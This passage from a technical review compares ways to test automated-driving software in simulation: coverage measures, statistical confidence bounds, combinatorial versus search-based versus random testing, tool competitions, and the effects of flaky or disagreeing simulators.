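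The argument depends on three assumptions: the search ranks tests by Pareto dominance on several numerical scores, the failure region has as many dimensions as there are scores, and no score or parameter is redundant. A Pareto search would cover the failures well if only the undominated tests counted as failures.

The argument also applies only to where a search ends up, not to the tests it runs on the way there. The experiment counted every failure from every generation, so the argument alone does not predict its result. A search that ran many spread-out tests before converging could cover the region reasonably well.

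The argument does not apply to searches without Pareto ranking, which Sorokin and colleagues did not test. These include novelty search, which rewards tests only for differing from earlier ones, and illumination search, which tries to fill every cell in a map of scenario features. The argument also does not apply to a search for the single highest score, but by similar reasoning that search would settle on one point, which covers even less than a line.

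Wu and colleagues got the opposite result in 2025, when points from their boundary search mapped hazardous regions better than random points did. The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on how many failures random testing should find. In 2,000 tests of the parking system, it should find about 72 failures under the lenient rule and 8 under the strict one, where its advantage was no longer clear. In Wu and colleagues' four-parameter function, it should find only one or two in 30,000 tests, too few to map the hazardous regions.

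Calculating CID requires knowing nearly all the failures beforehand, so it is a research tool. Even the three-parameter parking grid took 43 or 87 hours of simulation; the paper gives both figures. A grid with 25 values for each of six parameters would need 244 million runs. Testers therefore usually cannot report coverage of the failure region, although it is the measure they would most like to report.

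### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers cannot measure coverage of the failure region, so they use measures they can calculate and hope that tests with higher scores find more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) tested whether this holds for situation coverage, the share of all possible situations that the tests include. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists situation coverage alongside scenario coverage and requirements coverage as a criterion for choosing tests and deciding when to stop. Requirements coverage can miss faults in situations that nobody wrote a requirement for, such as overtaking an unusually wide vehicle.

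The experiment used a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on a randomly generated road map without crashing or leaving its lane. Three distances described each map: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Hawkins and Alexander divided each distance into six levels, which made 216 cells. The coverage-driven method generated 20,000 maps but simulated only those that filled an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. The researchers planted seven faults in the car's software, ran every map once with each fault, and repeated the experiment five times.

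| Average result | Coverage-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Both methods found all seven faults across their maps, and Hawkins and Alexander judged the difference between them too small to matter in practice. Random testing ran more maps and so made more total detections, about 980 against 860. In further coverage-driven runs, the share of cells filled explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

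The experiment had little chance of showing an advantage. The researchers had picked the faults that were easiest to trigger, and about a third of runs included an accident even with no fault planted. If a planted fault was active in such a run, the simulation counted the accident as caused by that fault. Such accidents could account for up to 2.3 of the seven faults that either method "found" per map.

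Coverage-driven runs found the two faults that involved overtaking 16 percentage points more often, probably because longer routes gave the car more reason to overtake. They found the other faults 3 to 6 points more often. This suggests that a coverage measure helps when its categories are related to what triggers a fault, and map distances were related to few of these triggers.

To account for the background accidents, *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) runs the same 100 situations with and without planted faults, using the same random seeds, and attributes only the extra crashes to the faults. It also replaces the earlier work's simple road maps with intersections in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

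### When testing may stop

A coverage target gives the tester a stopping point, but Zhao and colleagues object that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They argue that the stopping point should depend on how much risk the assessors will accept. Applying that rule requires a probability, which random tests can provide.

Suppose n independent random tests all pass, and let p be the probability that a test drawn the same way fails. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, with tests in place of miles, gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

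p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 passes, the limit is 0.3%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. In the braking example, passing 500 tests drawn uniformly from the grid puts the failing share below 0.6%, or 60 combinations. If those 60 were among the 100 most common in traffic, the car could still fail in more than a third of real braking cases. If the tests are instead drawn from the recorded distribution, p is the probability of failure in a braking case on the road, to the extent that the fitted distribution is accurate.

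Zhao and colleagues call this the probability of failure per scenario. Like Op den Camp and de Gelder, they weight each logical scenario by its share of traffic, and their formulas show why equal effort on every logical scenario can be a mistake. Suppose a tester has 10,000 tests for 100 logical scenarios, and the car fails in 1% of cases in just one of them. With 100 tests per scenario, the tester has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that scenario makes up 10% of traffic, tests sampled in proportion to traffic would almost certainly find the fault. If it makes up 0.01%, they would have about a 1% chance. Equal effort is better at finding the rare fault, but the common fault would cause a thousand times as many failures on the road.

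Applying the 3/n bound to an adaptive search, whose tests depend on earlier results, can give a bound that is far too low. Suppose a search begins with 50 random tests and runs another 950 around the closest call among them, and all 1,000 pass. Treating them all as random would give a bound of 0.3%. But the 950 later tests would all miss a failure region that fills 1% of the space in another corner, and there is a 61% chance that the first 50 would miss it too. Only the first 50 support a bound, of about 6%. To claim 0.3%, the tester would have to finish the search, freeze the software and run 1,000 fresh random tests without a failure.

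A covering array gives no such bound either, since the tester chose its tests by rule. It does support the claim that none of the listed combinations failed in the tests that contained them.

### Why a failed test cannot simply be extended

The ISO 21448 standard gives an example of the same calculation for road driving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the steps for emergency braking, where the hazard is braking for no reason. To show with 95% confidence that such events happen no more often than an acceptable rate of A per kilometre, the system must drive about 3/A km without one. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) assumes that human drivers have one fatal accident per 250 million km and that the tolerable rate for a car's perception software is between a twentieth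 and a thousandth of that. Showing that the software meets such a rate would take between 15 billion and 750 billion km of driving without a fatal accident.

If an event occurs, the test has failed, and the developers may have to modify the system and start again. They cannot keep driving until the total looks good enough. A test designed from the start to allow one event needs a distance of 4.74/A. If the developers plan for 3/A, see one event and only then extend to 4.74/A, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting the rules for interim checks before the test begins.

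Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the test distance, including scenario-based testing, and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road driving. One way is to split the hazard into a trigger and the system's response and bound each separately. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the product of the two holds with at least 95% confidence.

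Suppose a car completes a million simulated cut-ins drawn from the highD distribution without crashing. The upper bound on its crash probability is then 3.7 per million cut-ins, slightly more than 3/n because the confidence level is above 95%. Multiplying this by the recorded rate of cut-ins, also rounded up for uncertainty, gives less than 0.3 cut-in crashes per million kilometres. The claim applies only to cut-ins on motorways similar to those in highD, and it depends on the simulator being accurate.

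Zhao and colleagues propose checking that last condition by comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. In their worked example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points but gets only 83%, so the simulator does not qualify until its developers improve it. The check works because near misses are fairly common. A few hundred road scenarios will usually contain no crashes, so a simulator that wrongly shows none would appear to match.

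## Efficiency: what direct comparisons have found

One test method is more efficient than another if it gives testers more of what they want for the same budget. Testers want different things, so the most efficient method by one measure can be the least efficient by another.

| Aim | Measure of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Start debugging | Tests until the first failure |
| Collect many failures to study | Failures per test |
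| Learn every way the system fails | Distinct kinds of failure within a fixed budget |
| Estimate a crash rate | Tests needed for a given precision |

Suppose 4% of random tests end in a crash. It then takes 25 tests on average to see the first crash, and 1,000 tests produce about 40, which is enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% of its true value. But if one kind of crash occurs only once in 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 tests will miss it.

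The failure rate in random testing also limits how much faster a better method can be. Each test can find at most one failure, so if 4% of random tests fail, no search can find failures more than 25 times as fast. The Michigan team's dense reinforcement learning could reach speed-ups of 1,000 times or more because crashes were so rare in its simulated natural traffic.

Most comparisons count tests, but hours of computing are the better unit when some tests take longer to run than others. Sorokin and colleagues combined a fast simulator with an accurate one, so they compared methods by the number of failures each confirmed in a fixed time.

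### Two emergency-braking prototypes

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two industrial prototypes of an emergency-braking function in a detailed simulator. They built one input model from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, and used it for every method. Each scenario includes the car under test, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. One pedestrian crosses from the right, sometimes from behind a parked car. The other crosses from the left, where nothing hides them and the system has longer to react.

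The team distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either pedestrian with the front or the side of the car. They ran four kinds of test set:

- A pairwise covering array, with 978 tests.
- A three-way covering array, with 21,418 tests.
- Ten random sets of 978 tests each.
- Ten sets from a genetic algorithm that looked for a low time-to-collision. Each set combined six separate searches, which started from 40 random scenarios and ran for five generations, and contained 897 to 1,024 tests.

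The table gives the results, with averages in brackets where there were ten sets.

| | Search | Random | Pairwise | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1: failures per set | 104–267 (198) | 29–52 (39) | 36 | 1,851 |
| Prototype 1: share of tests that failed | 20% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Prototype 1: crash types per set | 2–5 (3.3) | 2–4 (2.8) | 4 | 5 |
| Prototype 2: failures per set | 109–661 (397) | 18–49 (34) | 77 | 1,898 |
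| Prototype 2: share of tests that failed | 42% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Prototype 2: crash types per set | 3–4 (3.4) | 3–4 (3.1) | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs of values covered | 75% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The search found 5 times as many failures per test as random testing on prototype 1 and 12 times as many on prototype 2. But it found only slightly more kinds of failure than random testing and fewer than the pairwise set. Klück and colleagues suggest this is because crashes with the pedestrian from the right were easy to find on prototype 1, so the search kept returning to them. On that prototype, 98% of the failures it found were of the two types involving that pedestrian.

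Only the three-way set found all five types on both prototypes, but it had 22 times as many tests as any of the others. The pairwise set also found all five on prototype 2. On prototype 1 it missed only the crash with the vehicle ahead, which occurred in just 2 of the 21,418 three-way tests. At that rate, a set of 978 tests would have about a 9% chance of including such a crash. Together, the ten random sets for prototype 1 contain all five types in 9,780 tests, and so do the ten search sets.

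The experiment gives little information about how long each method takes to find a first failure. With a failure rate near 4%, the 40 random scenarios that start each search have about an 80% chance of including a crash before the algorithm chooses any. An earlier paper from the same group, *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation*, measured search time directly by running each method until it reached a target time-to-collision or ran out of attempts. A genetic algorithm needed fewer tests than either random testing or simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to keep exploring.

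Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They suggest search for finding failures quickly during development and combinatorial sets for the final assessment of a mature system, and add that random tests may be enough early on, when failures are common. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a case study. Quasi-random tests covered the parameter space and helped to show patterns in it, while an adaptive search could reach critical scenarios sooner.

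### The missing crashes with the pedestrian from the left

On prototype 2, 286 of the 21,418 three-way tests (1.3%) ended in a frontal crash with the pedestrian from the left, but none of the 9,780 random tests did. This difference is hard to explain. The three-way set's larger size can't be the whole reason, because at the same rate the random tests should have produced about 130 of these crashes.

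The number of pedestrians is an obvious possible explanation, because a test can include this crash only if it has both pedestrians. Klück and colleagues do not report how many tests in each set had both. The three-way set must have had many, since it has to include every possible combination of three parameter values, and some of those parameters, such as speed and starting position, describe the pedestrian from the left. If all 21,418 tests in the three-way set had two pedestrians, and the random sets had zero, one or two equally often, a third of the random tests would have had two pedestrians, and about 44 crashes would still be expected among them.

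The random sets may even have had more tests with two pedestrians than that. Klück and colleagues write that they drew each parameter's value at random and then removed the invalid tests. If a test has only one pedestrian, all the other pedestrian's parameters must be "NULL", meaning absent. Their example of this rule lists seven such parameters. If each had five possible values, one of them "NULL", a random draw would be 4⁷ = 16,384 times as likely to give seven real values as seven "NULL"s, and the rule removes every mixture of the two. Nearly all the surviving tests would then have two pedestrians, and the expected number of crashes would again be at least 130.

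The results for prototype 1 also count against this explanation. Random tests on it hit the pedestrian from the left 10 times, counting frontal and side crashes, but would have done so 112 times at the three-way set's rate. Klück and colleagues report a single coverage figure for random testing on the two prototypes, so they probably ran the same random sets on both. If a shortage of two-pedestrian tests caused this elevenfold difference, it would also reduce the expected frontal crashes on prototype 2 from 130 to about 12. The chance of then seeing none would be less than 1 in 100,000.

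The number of pedestrians could therefore explain part of the gap, but other values in the tests must also differ. The pairwise set had one frontal crash with this pedestrian on prototype 2, where the three-way set's rate predicts 13, so the three-way set may contain the dangerous combination unusually often. A program that builds a covering array can often choose some of a test's values freely, because the test already covers the required combinations. If the program kept choosing the same value, and that value happened to be dangerous, the crash count would rise without the failure region being any larger. This can't be confirmed from the published figures, but counting how often each value appears in each set would show whether it happened.

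Until someone makes that count, the 286 crashes are weak evidence about how often three-way sets find this failure. The pairwise set's single crash is better evidence for combinatorial design, because the random sets found none with ten times as many tests, but it is still only one crash.

### A search around recorded crashes

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, measured how many of the dangerous scenarios in a limited parameter space each method could find. Zhou selected 143 crashes between two passenger cars from a Chinese database of crashes recorded on video, took the most common type (rear-end), and reconstructed speeds and distances. The logical scenario has the same four parameters as the braking example, but with narrower ranges: own speed from 9 to 16.5 m/s, lead speed from 5.5 to 15.5 m/s, gap from 13.5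 to 32.5 m, and deceleration from 0.05 to 1.85 m/s².

The system under test was version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Zhou reports 60,480 concrete scenarios, but the stated step sizes give 67,200. They allow ten values for deceleration, whereas the reported number matches nine.

The search changes one scenario at a time:

1. It raises or lowers one parameter by a random amount, favouring the kinds of change that have led to dangerous runs before.
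2. It looks for scenarios close to the changed one that it has not yet run, and picks one of the nearest.
3. It simulates that scenario and records the smallest time-to-collision.
4. If the new scenario is more dangerous than the current one, the search continues from it. If not, the search still moves there with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in time-to-collision and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

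When the temperature T is 1, the search has a 61% chance of moving to a scenario that is half a second safer. When T is 0.1, the chance is 0.7%. The search therefore explores widely at first and stays near dangerous scenarios as T falls. Zhou resets the temperature periodically so that the search can leave one group of crashes and look for another.

Zhou compared this search with the same search without step 2, with a genetic algorithm, and with random tests. A scenario counted as safety-critical if its smallest time-to-collision was 2 seconds or less. The last row of the table is calculated from Zhou's other figures.

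| | Zhou's search | Without step 2 | Genetic algorithm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its tests that were safety-critical | 84% | 51% | 57% | 19% |
| Crashes found | 97% | 78% | 77% | 25% |
| Near-crashes found (up to 0.5 s) | 92% | 77% | 83% | 26% |
| Scenarios of 0.5 to 1 s found | 84% | 71% | 74% | 24% |
| Scenarios of 1 to 2 s found | 72% | 60% | 74% | 25% |
| All safety-critical scenarios found | 82% | 69% | 76% | 25% |

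The paper's abstract gives the search's coverage of safety-critical scenarios as 84%, but that is the share of its tests that were safety-critical. The coverage works out at about 82%, so the mistake makes little difference here. The two measures differ more for random testing, at 19% and 25%.

The budgets also need correcting, because Zhou reports 11,000 tests for each method, but the percentages are consistent with each other only if the three baselines ran about 15,000 each. In that case, the paper understates the advantage of Zhou's search, which found more crashes than the baselines with about a quarter fewer tests.

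Zhou's coverage figures are probably more trustworthy than the formula behind them implies. The formula defines coverage as a share of the scenarios that at least one of the four methods found, so a score could be high even if all four missed many scenarios. But the totals implied by the percentages for crashes, near-crashes and the other classes add up to 60,480 scenarios, more than the four methods could have tested between them. Zhou therefore probably knew the result for every scenario in the grid.

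On those figures, about 2,600 of the 60,480 scenarios (4.3%) end in a crash, and the search found about 2,530 of them in 11,000 tests. Random testing without repeats would need roughly 58,600 tests to find as many, so the search was about five times as efficient.

Two features of the set-up limit the conclusions that can be drawn about Apollo. Zhou removed outliers before setting the ranges, so the lead car's average deceleration never exceeds about 2 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop. The deceleration also varies randomly during a run, so a scenario that narrowly avoids a crash in one run might end in one the next time. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* also reports that runs with identical values of the two parameters the search controlled gave different results, mostly because other conditions, such as road geometry, had changed.

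### Competitions between road generators

Competitions compare tools from different teams by running them on the same simulator with the same budget. In one series, held at software testing workshops, the tools generate roads to try to make a lane-keeping system drive off them. The roads are flat, with two lanes and no other traffic. Five tools took part in the 2021 edition (Panichella, 2021).

*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) gave six tools three hours per run against each of two systems: the simulator's built-in driver, which is given the whole road in advance, and Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. To reward variety, the organisers described each failure by four features, such as the sharpest bend and how much the steering varied. They divided each feature into ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. Each tool's score was the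 number of cells it filled, out of those that at least one tool filled.

CRAG, which uses a combinatorial model of road lengths and curvatures, won with an average of 43 failures per run against the built-in driver and 6 against Dave-2. RIGAA, which combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, came second with averages of 30 and 4. WOGAN, which is based on a generative neural network, produced far more roads than any other tool. With the built-in driver, it produced 736 per run, compared with CRAG's 278, but almost half of them were invalid, for example because they crossed themselves, and it found 23 failures.

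CRAG won again the next year, against two other tools, in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024). Biagiola and Klikovits added a second measure of variety by grouping all the failures by similarity and counting the groups each tool reached.

| | CRAG | AmbieGenVAE | OptAngle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in driver: failures per run | 41 | 49 | 167 |
| Built-in driver: groups reached | 24% | 26% | 15% |
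| Dave-2: failures per run | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Dave-2: groups reached | 96% | 35% | 13% |
| Final score for variety | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Against the built-in driver, the search tool OptAngle found four times as many failures as CRAG but reached fewer groups. Ranking the tools by failures per hour on that system would have put last year's winner at the bottom. Against Dave-2, CRAG led on both measures.

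These results support combinatorial design, but CRAG combines it with search. Biagiola and Klikovits explain that the combinatorial part chooses the general shape of the road and the search samples exact geometries within it. CRAG's better results may therefore come as much from combining the two methods as from the covering array. The tested systems are also simple, and a lane-keeping function on an empty road can fail in fewer ways than a car in traffic.

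In a newer series of competitions, tools select or order existing tests. This matters to developers who change their software often and can't repeat every test each time. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools that select a subset of the tests. In the 2026 edition, the task was to order all the tests so that failures appear early.

Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, scored the order with a standard measure, the average percentage of faults detected:

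APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n),

where n is the number of tests and m the number that fail. If a set of ten tests has two failures, in positions 1 and 3, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they are in positions 5 and 9, it is 0.35. A random order scores 0.5 on average. Because some simulations take much longer than others, the organisers also used a version that counts simulation time instead of positions.

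The only entry, ITEP4SDC, scored 0.79, against 0.50 for a random order. On average, it reached the first failure in 38% of the simulation time and the last in 52%. These averages include only the sets of tests for which it returned an order, and it failed to return one for 35,659 of the 41,600 sets. A developer would need a fallback, such as a random order, for six sets out of seven.

### Estimating how much a system helps

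Some comparisons judge methods by how precisely they estimate an average over many scenarios. *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (Yang, Imberg and colleagues, 2025) compared methods this way, using data and simulation tools from Volvo Cars to estimate how much an experimental emergency-braking system would reduce crashes, impact speeds and injuries.

Yang and colleagues started with 44 reconstructed rear-end crashes on fast Swedish roads. In each, they replaced the following driver's braking with a model that has two parameters: how much longer the driver keeps looking away after the danger becomes visible, and how hard the driver then brakes. They took the probability of each value from recorded driving, then simulated every combination of 67 glance lengths, 15 braking levels and 44 crashes, with and without the system, for a total of 88,440 simulations. The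 system prevented 84.5% of the simulated crashes and cut the average impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 km/h, counting a prevented crash as zero.

With the true answer known, they could measure how far each sampling method's estimate fell from it. They repeated each method 200 times and compared three:

- Density sampling draws scenarios in proportion to their real-world probability, which is essentially plain Monte Carlo.
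- Severity sampling also favours scenarios expected to lead to severe crashes, using weights fixed in advance.
- Active sampling trains a model on the results so far and uses its predictions to update the weights after each batch.

All three methods correct for how often they draw each scenario, as importance sampling does. In the basic comparison, active sampling had the smallest error, except with few simulations, when the methods had about the same error.

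Severity sampling became about as accurate as active sampling when the researchers added either of two methods that use knowledge of the problem. The first was stratification, which takes an equal share of the tests from each of the 44 crashes so that those that easily lead to collisions do not dominate. The second was a set of rules for skipping simulations whose results follow from earlier ones. For example, if a driver who looks away for one second and brakes at 6 m/s² avoids the crash, then a driver who looks away for less time and brakes harder avoids it too.

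The skipping rules mattered more than the choice between the two. After 6,000 simulations, they had reduced active sampling's error by 32 to 89%, depending on the quantity estimated. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, as it does for plain sampling, achieving a 32% reduction without the rules would take about twice as many simulations, and an 89% reduction would take about 80 times as many.

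The rules need much the same assumption as importance sampling's guarantee against undetected underestimates, namely that a case that is worse on every parameter is at least as dangerous. This is reasonable for two parameters that describe how slow or weak a reaction is. Yang and colleagues also note that the rules are hard to apply when a machine-learning model generates scenarios directly from data, because such scenarios may have no parameters to compare.

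In the same study, active sampling lost little accuracy when the batch of simulations run in parallel grew from 44 to 132, but noticeably more at 440, because the model was updated with new results less often. A team with hundreds of processors may still finish sooner with larger batches, even though it has to run more simulations.

Yang and colleagues caution that their methods suit estimating averages and may be less effective for finding extreme cases, for which they suggest techniques such as Bayesian optimisation. Crashes were also common in their simulations, occurring in 38.5% of runs without the system. If crashes were rarer, active sampling would have few to learn from at the start. It uses density sampling when its model has too little data, so the first crashes would take about as long to appear as under plain Monte Carlo.

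## Why the published comparisons do not settle the matter

No published study appears to have tested all three families on the same driving system. Klück and colleagues ran covering arrays, random tests and a genetic algorithm on their emergency-braking prototypes, but no scenarios from recorded traffic. The Volvo study by Yang and colleagues compared sampling at real-world probabilities with an adaptive method, but included no covering array. Zhou took parameter ranges from recorded crashes, then compared only search algorithms and random tests.

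Nearly all of these studies include random testing, but "random" means different things in them. Klück and colleagues drew every value with equal probability, and about 4% of their random tests failed. In the natural traffic that Feng and colleagues simulated, about one test in a million ended in a crash. No method can beat a 4% baseline by more than 25-fold, so a search's twelvefold gain over that baseline can't go on the same scale as another method's 500-fold gain over a one-in-a-million baseline.

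### Different scores and unequal budgets

The studies also measure different things. Klück and colleagues counted failures, while Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 testing experts from industry and research for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*. One expert thought the biggest challenge was finding a conversion between scenarios and mileage, the unit of accident statistics.

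Budgets also differ. Klück and colleagues' three-way array was 22 times the size of their other sets. A single covering array also gives no measure of spread. The ten searches on their second prototype, with nearly equal budgets, found between 109 and 661 failures each, while the one pairwise set found 77. If the researchers had run only one search, they could have reported anywhere from 1.4 to 8.6 times as many failures as the pairwise set found.

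The missing spread in failure counts is easy to measure. Shuffling the order of the parameters and their values before generating the array will usually produce a different array with the same coverage. Running the tests from ten such arrays would show whether 77 failures was typical.

### Tuning and weak baselines

Researchers who propose an algorithm usually choose its settings after trial runs and give the competing methods less attention. If a team tries ten equally good settings, runs each once and reports the best, it can overstate its algorithm's performance by chance. With results as varied as those Klück and colleagues got on the second prototype, it could report 661 failures, two-thirds more than the average of 397. Running the chosen setting again with new random seeds would expose the error.

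The choice of baselines matters as much. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists the baselines that studies use. Several studies use random generation, and several use L2C, an existing method for generating critical scenarios. A new search that beats both may be an advance on earlier searches, but the result does not show how it would compare with a covering array or a well-tuned search.

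### Simple systems and small parameter spaces

Many of the tested systems perform only one task. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of more than 32,000 simulated tests to study which roads make a lane-keeping function leave its lane. Each test consists only of a road's shape, with no intersections or roundabouts. Three search-based generators produced all the roads, so patterns in the data may partly reflect which roads those algorithms tend to produce. Such a dataset provides no basis for judging how the families would compare on a car in traffic.

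Small parameter spaces have a similar effect. In the parking experiment of Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, random testing covered the failure region better than a genetic algorithm did. That system had three parameters, for which 2,000 tests are as dense as a grid with 12 or 13 values of each. For ten parameters, 2,000 tests are as dense as a grid with about two values of each. Random testing might still do better with ten parameters, but this experiment is weak evidence that it would.

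Researchers have good reason to keep the search space small, because measuring how much of the failure region a method covers usually takes a full grid. One of the three *SimFusion* case studies, a lane change in traffic, has ten search variables. A grid with ten values of each would contain 10 billion tests, and one machine would need roughly 100,000 years to run them at about five minutes per test in the accurate simulator. Sorokin and colleagues therefore scored each method against the groups of failures that any of their four methods had found. Their own method reached 88%, but a kind of failure that all four missed would not lower that score.

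### Repeated runs with different results

Most comparisons assume that running the same test twice gives the same result. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator, driving system and test type (1,000 tests for each combination, except 100 for the one with Transfuser) and ran each test ten times. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs, for the safety requirement whose verdict changed most often.

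| Simulator | Driving system | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, with several neural networks | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 40% |
| BeamNG, with traffic | Built-in driver | 74% |
| BeamNG, empty road | Built-in driver | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver. The verdict on whether the car stayed in lane changed in 1% of tests on an empty road and in 67% of tests with traffic and a more complicated map. The road-generation competitions use empty roads, so their results are probably repeatable, but the same simplicity limits what they show about other driving.

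Flakiness also changes the number of failures a method appears to find. In the BeamNG tests with traffic, running each test once revealed 240 violations of the lane requirement, while running each ten times revealed 669 tests with at least one violation. Verdicts also changed between runs in 669 tests, so apparently no test failed every time. For Pylot, the number of tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66.

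The figures for CARLA's built-in driver are inconsistent. Amini and colleagues report that the car came too close to another vehicle in 645 of the 1,000 tests when they ran each test ten times, but in none when they ran each test once. Yet the result for this requirement changed between runs in only 66 tests, so at least 579 should have failed every time. One of the numbers is probably wrong, and the Pylot and BeamNG results are better evidence.

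These effects probably favour adaptive search when researchers compare methods by counting failures. Suppose a borderline scenario ends in a crash in 10% of runs. A grid that includes it once has a 10% chance of recording a failure. A search that tries ten nearly identical scenarios has a 65% chance of recording at least one, and if it does, it will test more scenarios in the same area. The search has found a risky area, but its count is higher partly because it tried that area more often.

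*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation between repeated CARLA runs with the same starting conditions. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* that 31.3% of the scenarios in a CARLA benchmark were potentially flaky.

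In the follow-up *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a driving system that uses camera and lidar data. The number of rule violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). This criterion is broader than a changed verdict, because a run with one collision and a run with two count as different even though both fail. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most.

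In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs began to differ within the first three observations CARLA sent to the car. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore trace most of the variation to how CARLA sets up a scenario, and think fixing this could make its results much more repeatable. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though with a different driving system and easier traffic.

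Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, excluded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. This makes the data cleaner but can remove borderline cases that matter for safety. When two members of Amini's team watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, they found physically impossible events in only one.

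### Failures that disappear in another simulator

A failure that occurs every time in one simulator may not occur in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on scenarios with a pedestrian. In PreScan, a search found 164 scenarios that were close calls but did not break a safety requirement. When the researchers reran them in Pro-SiVIC, 100 (61%) were no longer close calls.

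Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. They compared three ways of searching:

- A search in one simulator, where 47% of the failures were valid.
- Two separate searches in different simulators, each rerunning the other's tests, where 65% were valid.
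- A search that ran every test in two simulators at once, where 70% were valid.

Searches in one simulator generally found more failures in total than searches in a pair. On one of the three systems, the best single-simulator search also found about as many valid failures as the best pair. The ranking therefore depends on whether the researcher counts all failures, valid failures or the share of failures that are valid. It also depends on the simulators. When BeamNG ran together with Donkey, another simulator, 99% of the failures were valid for one system and 25% for another.

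Agreement is even lower between a simple simulator and a detailed one. In the *SimFusion* experiments, only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the driving system and on which simulator the researchers started from. The scenarios came from both random tests and searches.

But a failure that occurs in only one simulator can be real. A crash caused by late detection, for example, can occur only in a simulator that models the car's sensors. Requiring a simple and a detailed simulator to agree would discard the failures that justify the detailed one's extra computing. The rule makes more sense for simulators of similar quality, as in the lane-keeping study, but even there it would accept a false failure caused by an error common to all three.

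The experts Beringhoff and colleagues interviewed said that simulation tools interpret the same standard scenario format differently. If a comparison runs each family's tests in a different tool, its results may therefore reflect differences between the tools rather than between the families.

### Costs that comparisons leave out

A test budget usually covers simulation runs but not the work done beforehand. Parashar and Fan say that methods based on sampling and optimisation leave out the effort of generating test cases. Glasmacher and colleagues noted in 2023 that generating scenarios costs less than extracting them from recorded traffic, but that they knew of no quantified proof that generation was economically viable.

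The omitted work differs between families. Naturalistic methods need recordings and labels, designed sets need an expert to write the input model, and searches need tuning and sometimes a trained surrogate. In the lane-keeping study, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the simulators would give different results, so that the search could skip those tests. The training data came from ten earlier searches. For two of the systems, each search had a six-hour budget, so collecting the data to improve a six-hour search took up to 60 hours of simulation.

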